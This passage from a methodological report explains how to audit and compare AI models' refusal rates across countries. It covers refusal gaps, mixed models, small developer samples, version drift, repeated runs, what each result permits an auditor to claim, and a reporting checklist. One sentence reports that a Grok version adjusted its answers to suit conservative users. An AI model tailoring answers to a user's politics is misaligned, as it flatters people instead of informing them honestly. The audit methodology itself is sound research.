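The Board's figures can also be used to compare developers by each model's gap, which is its refusal rate for restrictive countries minus its rate for permissive ones. The gap was 28 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 26 for DeepSeek-R1. Among the six American models with published figures, it was 43 for Claude Sonnet 4, 30 for Llama 4 Maverick, 29 for Gemini 3 Pro, 1 for GPT-5.2, and 0 for Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast.

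The average gap is 27 points for the DeepSeek models and about 17 for the American ones, but this difference is not enough to claim that Chinese models defer more to repressive governments. Both DeepSeek models rank in the middle, and of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models, 10 have an average gap at least as large as DeepSeek's. Adding the missing American models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, would probably change little, since the overall rates imply that their gaps average somewhere near 23 points.

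Counting companies instead of models makes the sample even smaller. If Google's two models count as one, DeepSeek ranks third of six companies, behind Anthropic and Meta. With one Chinese company and five American ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, so no result could have been convincing.

Refusal gaps alone don't distinguish between models from the two countries of origin in this audit. They also measure loyalty to Beijing only roughly, because China is just one of the five restrictive countries.

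Liu and colleagues' matched requests separate the Chinese and American models better because they isolate China. The gap between China and foreign democracies was about 62 points for the four Chinese models and 23 for the four American ones, a difference of 39 points. They still don't attribute that difference to Chinese regulation, because no auditor can randomly assign developers to countries.

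### Mixed models

Mixed models (statistical formulas, not AI systems) are a common way to handle several kinds of clustering at once. An ordinary regression treats every response as a separate piece of evidence. A mixed model also estimates a baseline for each country, question or AI system, so an effect has to be distinguishable from the differences between them.

The Board's version has roughly this form:

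log odds of refusal = overall level + effect of a restrictive country + baselines for the AI system, the country and the target

The log odds of refusal are the logarithm of the ratio of refusals to fulfilled requests. For flyers and poems, the Board estimated that a restrictive country raised the log odds by 2.16, and raising e to that power gives an odds ratio of about 8.6. The country baselines keep the 400 answers about Thailand from counting as 400 separate tests of Thai law.

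This formula gives each AI system its own general strictness but assumes the effect is the same for all of them. The actual gaps range from 0 to 43 points, so a version with a separate effect for each system would describe the data better. With only ten systems, however, any estimate of how much the effect varies would be imprecise.

An auditor also has to decide which factors to treat as "random", meaning that the items tested are a sample from a larger population, and which to treat as "fixed", meaning that only the items tested matter. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions and wordings as random, because researchers want results that hold for similar questions. It treats AI models as fixed, because researchers usually pick them on purpose.

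*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for questions, separating a system's performance on the questions in a test from its performance on all similar questions. Two systems can differ significantly on the test's questions but not on all similar ones.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter, using a simulated example in which three AI models graded language learners' writing. The scores had a reliability of 0.98 (out of 1) as the judgments of those three models, but only 0.93 as a guide to the scores any capable model would give. A report can use either figure if it states which claim it is making.

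### From a few developers to a country

Claims about "Chinese AI" or "American AI" generalise from a sample of developers, which is usually tiny. Pan and Xu's regression, for example, uses 145 questions per model and puts BaiChuan's refusal rate about 60 percentage points above GPT-3.5's, with a 95% interval of roughly 53 to 67. That estimate is fairly precise for BaiChuan, but it doesn't show how other Chinese developers' models behave.

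The four Chinese models' refusal rates average about 35%. If we treat the four models as a random sample of Chinese models, the 95% interval for the true average runs from about 2% to 67%. Adding questions wouldn't narrow the interval much, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the differences between the four companies' models.

The four weren't a random sample either, so even this wide interval understates the uncertainty. The data show that these two groups of models differ, but don't give a reliable rate for models Pan and Xu didn't test.

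The number of models in a study is easy to inflate by accident. Pan and Xu's regression has 15 rows of results for nine models, because some appear at more than one randomness setting. Ernie Bot has three rows, with refusal rates of 31.7%, 32.0% and 32.0%. Pan and Xu label the rows clearly, but a reader who counted each row as a model would think the study covered seven Chinese models instead of four.

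Larger panels don't fully solve the problem. According to Didenko and colleagues, tests that should have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12% when 11 to 20 models serve as the clusters. Models from one company probably share training text and policies, so they add less information than the same number of models from different companies.

### New versions and repeated runs

A result applies only to the model version tested, at the time it was tested. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations. The newer version no longer adjusted its answers to suit liberal users but still did so for conservative ones. The two versions also differed in which users they answered. Nobody can now check the earlier result, because xAI no longer offers Grok 3.

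A model's behaviour can also change without a new version number. Dai and colleagues recorded a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text in August 2025, with no announcement from OpenAI. An auditor who tested Chinese models in July and GPT-4.1 in late August would have mistaken a change over time for a difference between developers. Testing every model in the same few days, in mixed order, avoids this.

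Changes over time can also be useful evidence. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion drugs. Legal caution is a plausible explanation, but the timing could be a coincidence. It would help to calculate a difference of differences, comparing the change in these refusals with the change in refusals of pages about other medicines. If refusals of the other pages stayed level, a general tightening of medical answers would become less likely, though OpenAI might still have changed its abortion policy for another reason.

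Repeated runs are the least valuable use of a budget if the aim is a precise average. In Kishore's simulation, running one prompt on one model five times raised reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs spread over two wordings and two models reached 0.88. Didenko and colleagues cite another analysis in which increasing the number of runs from 1 to 20 raised a similar measure from 0.347 to 0.365. The gains depend on the data, but averaging over repeats can't remove the peculiarities of a single wording.

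Some repeats are still necessary, because filters that read answers can block one attempt and miss the next. They are needed even with the randomness setting at zero. Didenko and colleagues describe a test at that setting in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model produced 80 different texts. Five runs per question, as the Board used, seem a reasonable compromise. The auditor should average them into one rate per question before calculating any error, so that five answers to the same question don't count as five questions.

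### What each result allows an auditor to claim

The wording below assumes matched questions and a difference larger than the sampling error.

| Result | Permitted wording | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| More refusals about one state, tested in one place | "This version refused more often about X than about Y on these questions." | Any statement about cause |
| The gap disappears abroad, other kinds of withholding don't rise, and the refusals match the legal codes | "The pattern fits territorial compliance." | "The law required each refusal." |
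| The gap remains abroad, and the answers favour the home state | "The answers are ideologically aligned with X." | "The developer intended this" or "the law played no part." |
| The gap remains abroad, and the answers don't favour the home state | "The pattern fits caution better than a slant." | "The caution is legal," unless a legal cue also changes the answers |
| Similar refusals about every state | "The model seems generally risk-averse," if it also passes a knowledge test | "The model is politically neutral." |
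| Withheld on the developer's service but not in a private copy of the same version | "The service withheld the answer." | "A government ordered it." |
| More refusals about countries that punish criticism | "Refusals were more common for these countries." | "Speech laws caused the refusals," if the countries also differ in other ways |
| Models from two countries differ, with few developers in each | "These models differed." | "Chinese models do this" or "American models do that." |
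| No significant difference | "The test was inconclusive," or "any difference is probably under 10 points" if an equivalence test supports it | "There is no difference." |
| Refusals rise after a new law | "The rise coincided with the law." | "The law caused the rise," without a comparison subject |

A second kind of evidence can justify stronger wording. For example, if a company confirms that it blocks a subject under a particular article of law, the auditor can write that the law caused its model's refusals on that subject.

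### A minimum reporting list

No standard list exists for audits of this kind. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide in 2026, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation in general as "only beginning to emerge". For a comparison across countries, a report should include at least the following:

- **Version and date.** Give the full identifier, the provider and the dates of the test. The Board lists "claude-sonnet-4-5@20250929", which identifies a dated release, but also "gemini-3-pro-preview", which has no date.
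- **Conditions.** State the location of the request, the account type, the system prompt, the randomness setting, and whether web search and optional filters were on.
- **Questions.** Publish every question in every language, with its legal code and the date of that code.
- **Sample sizes.** Give separate numbers for questions, wordings, repeats, target countries, models and developers. A single total of responses hides the ones that matter.
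- **Counts before exclusions.** Report answers, refusals, hedges and errors for each model, language and place, so that readers can recalculate the rates.
- **Coding checks.** Show how often the judge agreed with human coders in each language.
- **Planned comparisons.** Name the main comparison and its scale, chosen before the test, and say how many others the auditor tried.
- **Uncertainty.** Give an interval for each main result and state what counts as an independent unit.
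- **Individual results.** Show each model and each target country separately, since an average can combine a gap of 43 points with a gap of 0.
- **Raw responses.** Archive them in full, including visible reasoning, because the provider may withdraw the model.
- **Interests.** Disclose who paid for the audit and whether they sell a competing product.
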